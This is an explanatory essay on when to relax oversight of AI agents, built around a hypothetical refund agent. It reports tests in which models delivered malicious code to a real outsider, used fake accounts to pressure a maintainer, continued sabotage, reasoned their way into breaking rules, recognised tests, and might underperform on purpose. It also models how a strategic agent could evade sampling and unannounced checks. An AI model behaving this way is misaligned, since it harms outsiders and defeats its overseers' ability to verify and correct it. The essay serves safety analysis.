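A model's clean record can be a poor reason to trust its successors, because successive versions can behave very differently. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports running eight models through the same 100 simulated security exercises and measuring how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did, but the later GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, although some of that fall may have come from the newer model recognising the test.

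Starting again after every change would be excessive, since some changes are trivial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a useful compromise for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, it can instead include a "predetermined change control plan" in its first application, describing the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Other changes follow the usual rules.

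For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided it still finds a stated share of strokes. Under this plan, the maker couldn't add a search for tumours. A similar plan for the refund agent might look like this.

| Change | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| New wording in messages to customers | The record stands |
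| A lower limit on refunds | The record stands |
| Retraining on new products, with a pass on an agreed test | The record stands, but an employee checks half of refunds for a month |
| A new policy on damaged goods | The record for disputes starts again |
| A new underlying model | The whole record starts again |
| A new power, such as closing customers' accounts | That power starts with no record |

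For the agreed test, the shop could run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 archived refunds. The new version's error rate can exceed the old version's by no more than the share of cases in which their answers differ. If they differ in 50 cases, the increase is at most 0.5 percentage points, and an employee can read all 50 in under two hours. Suppose the old version made 12 errors, and the employee finds that the new one adds eight errors and corrects three. The new version then makes 17 errors, which gives an upper confidence bound of about 0.25%, so it fails the shop's 0.2% threshold.

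How long a reset delays reduced oversight depends on the threshold. The refund agent could earn it back after a month or two. But an agent that needs two years of operation to qualify will never do so if its developer replaces the model every three months. The company will be tempted to call every update minor to avoid a reset, which is a good reason to have somebody else classify the changes.

Unlike employees, copies of an agent share the same faults. If 1,000 shops each employ somebody to handle refunds, a few of those people may misread a new returns policy, but if the shops all use the same agent, either none of the copies will misread it or nearly all will.

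Shops that use the same agent can collect evidence faster by combining their records. Together, 1,000 shops can see ten million refunds in a month, which one shop would take 83 years to handle. But a bad update also affects every shop at once. In the earlier example, an update raised the agent's error rate to 2%, and a shop that restored full approval after three errors in its sample paid an average of 27 wrong refunds first. Across 1,000 shops, that would be 27,000 wrong refunds, costing about $1.1 million. If the supplier had first sent the update to ten shops, they would have paid 270 wrong refunds, costing about $11,000.

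Revocation should therefore apply to a version of the agent instead of a single copy. If one copy makes a serious error that others running the same software could repeat, the other shops need to know about it that day. Drivers are treated differently, since the authorities don't suspend everyone else's licence when one driver causes a crash.

### Agents that behave well because someone is watching

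Suppose the shop thinks a new agent has a 50% chance of being safe, a 45% chance of being careless, and a 5% chance of being strategic, meaning that it behaves well only under oversight. A careless agent commits a serious breach in one task in 1,000. Safe and strategic agents commit none under oversight.

After *n* tasks without a breach, the shop multiplies the starting probability of each type of agent by the chance that an agent of that type would produce this record. That chance is 1 for the safe and strategic agents and 0.999ⁿ for the careless one. The shop then divides each result by the total to get the new probabilities.

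| Tasks without a breach | Safe | Careless | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| 3,000 | 87% | 4% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 91% | Under 0.01% | 9% |

The long record nearly rules out a careless agent, so the chance that something is wrong with the agent falls from 50% to 9%. But the chance that the agent is strategic rises from 5% to 9%, because a strategic agent would produce the same record as a safe one. For the same reason, a safe agent remains ten times as likely as a strategic one, even after ten million tasks.

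A clean record can even make relaxing oversight look more dangerous. Let *C* be the harm that a careless agent would do with less oversight and *S* the harm that a strategic one would do. The expected harm is 0.45*C* + 0.05*S* before the record and about 0.091*S* after it, so the record raises the expected harm if *S* is more than 11 times *C*. A strategic agent that has waited for oversight to be relaxed might well do that much more harm than a careless one.

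The 5% figure is invented and may be far too high for a simple refund agent. The model also assumes that a strategic agent never misjudges whether people are watching. If it made this mistake in one supervised task in 10,000, a clean record of 30,000 tasks would reduce the probability that the agent is strategic to about 0.5%.

The shop's random sample also gives some protection. The employee chooses it only after the agent has proposed its refunds, so a strategic agent can't know which ones the employee will read and save its bad behaviour for the others. Each wrong refund has a 10% chance of being in the sample. If the employee recognises every wrong refund they read, an agent that makes ten has a 65% chance of being caught. Sampling is therefore useful against repeated small harms, but it has a 90% chance of missing a single disastrous act.

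### Models that recognise tests

A strategic agent would need a way to tell whether people were watching. Recent studies show that models often suspect they are being tested, and that it is hard to know how much this suspicion affects their behaviour.

In tests described in November 2025, AISI found no cases of three Anthropic models sabotaging research they were helping with. It warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that AISI's method might not catch this. In April 2026, AISI reported on tests of whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution about all these results, partly because models were recognising tests more often.

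The most detailed evidence comes from an incident in AISI's own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI had given the models access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters. Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

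AISI then replayed the incident in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it still attacked in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, and in 3 of 25 runs when the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack. All of the seven models in the main comparison except Opus 5.5 often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended on the question,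 and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

A shop can't predict how its agent will act from the agent's answers about the rules, much as a driving examiner can't judge someone's driving from the written test.

Mythos 5's conduct doesn't fit the strategic type neatly. It often concluded, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it treated signs that he used AI coding tools as evidence that he wasn't a real person, although many human developers use them. Every clearly invalid argument AISI found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" and suspects that training which rewards finishing tasks caused it, but didn't have enough information about the training to confirm this.

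A model that thinks it is in a test may therefore behave worse instead of better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

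Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 in AISI's 100 exercises, but they also considered much more often that they might be in a test of alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Such suspicion generally led models not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or recognition of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

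GPT-6 Astra's 32% attack rate might be higher than it would be in a real setting, because the model wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise. OpenAI has found that models sometimes believe they are in a simulation during real work too, in 0.76% of its internal traffic. AISI recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model says its surroundings are simulated. An earned-autonomy rule should also count these incidents, because otherwise an agent could keep a clean record by mistaking real work for a test.

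Most of this evidence comes from difficult security exercises, and much of it depends on the models' own written reasoning, which may not reflect why they acted. The refund shop can't use it to judge whether 5% is a reasonable starting figure for a strategic agent. But it does show that a model's good behaviour in a test it recognised is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

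Anthropic publishes its own assessments of whether its models might cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic rated this risk as low in August 2026, after rating it very low in February. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment would probably have come to light, and that safeguards would limit much of the harm if Anthropic is wrong. The argument rests partly on experience with earlier models, which is a kind of record. One limitation the report lists is that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

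METR agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but for a different reason. Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

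METR's earlier reviews contain some of the same reasoning. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied partly on limited capabilities. In March 2026, METR (2026) warned that test recognition might weaken Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, but also said that weeks of public use without a major incident had increased its confidence in the model. Those weeks were good evidence that the model wasn't careless, since a careless model would probably have caused trouble among so many users, but weaker evidence that it wasn't waiting for a better opportunity.

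Lack of capability is a sound reason to reduce oversight, but that reason may no longer hold when a better model arrives. In AISI's exercises, GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code to an outsider, but when it gave up on an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was practical obstacles. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which were more capable, both sometimes delivered such code. GPT-5.5's record was clean partly because the attack was too difficult, so it showed little about what a more capable successor would do.

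This is awkward for earned autonomy, because companies most want to reduce oversight of their most capable agents. A company that relies on an agent's limited capability needs to retest each new version, and a model might deliberately perform badly in those tests. In its report, Anthropic accepts that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

### Evidence other than a record

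Unannounced checks can distinguish a safe agent from a strategic one if the agent can't tell them from ordinary work. Suppose the shop puts the chance that its agent is strategic at 9%, as in the table above, and a strategic agent would misbehave in 5% of the cases in which it believed nobody was watching. If the shop secretly examines 50 such cases and finds nothing wrong, that chance falls to 0.8%. But if a strategic agent would recognise nine out of ten checks, the same 50 clean checks lower the chance only to about 7%.

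The value of a check depends on how realistic it is, which testers can measure by asking models to distinguish tests from real work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that models could not reliably tell from real deployment. Such tests may need frequent revision, since later models may detect differences that earlier ones missed.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings for signs of deception that don't appear in its behaviour. Suppose a method flags 80% of strategic models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If it doesn't flag the shop's model, the probability that the model is strategic falls from 9% to about 2%, a drop that a million more supervised refunds couldn't produce.

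The 80% would be hard to establish, however, because nobody has a collection of naturally strategic models to test the method on. Researchers can deliberately train models to misbehave and see whether the method detects them, but a model that became strategic by accident might be harder to detect. Anthropic similarly uses experience with adversarially designed training as evidence in its risk report, but concludes only that severe hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

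Limits on what the agent can do work whether or not it is strategic. In the earlier example, a daily cap meant that the refund agent could lose the shop at most $64,000 before people restored full approval. If there is a 9% chance that the agent is strategic, the expected loss is at most about $5,800. Checking only a tenth of refunds saves the shop $6,000 a month, so it could reasonably relax oversight without knowing whether the agent is strategic. If the agent controlled a chemical plant instead, a 9% chance would be far too high, and no supervised record, however long, would lower it.
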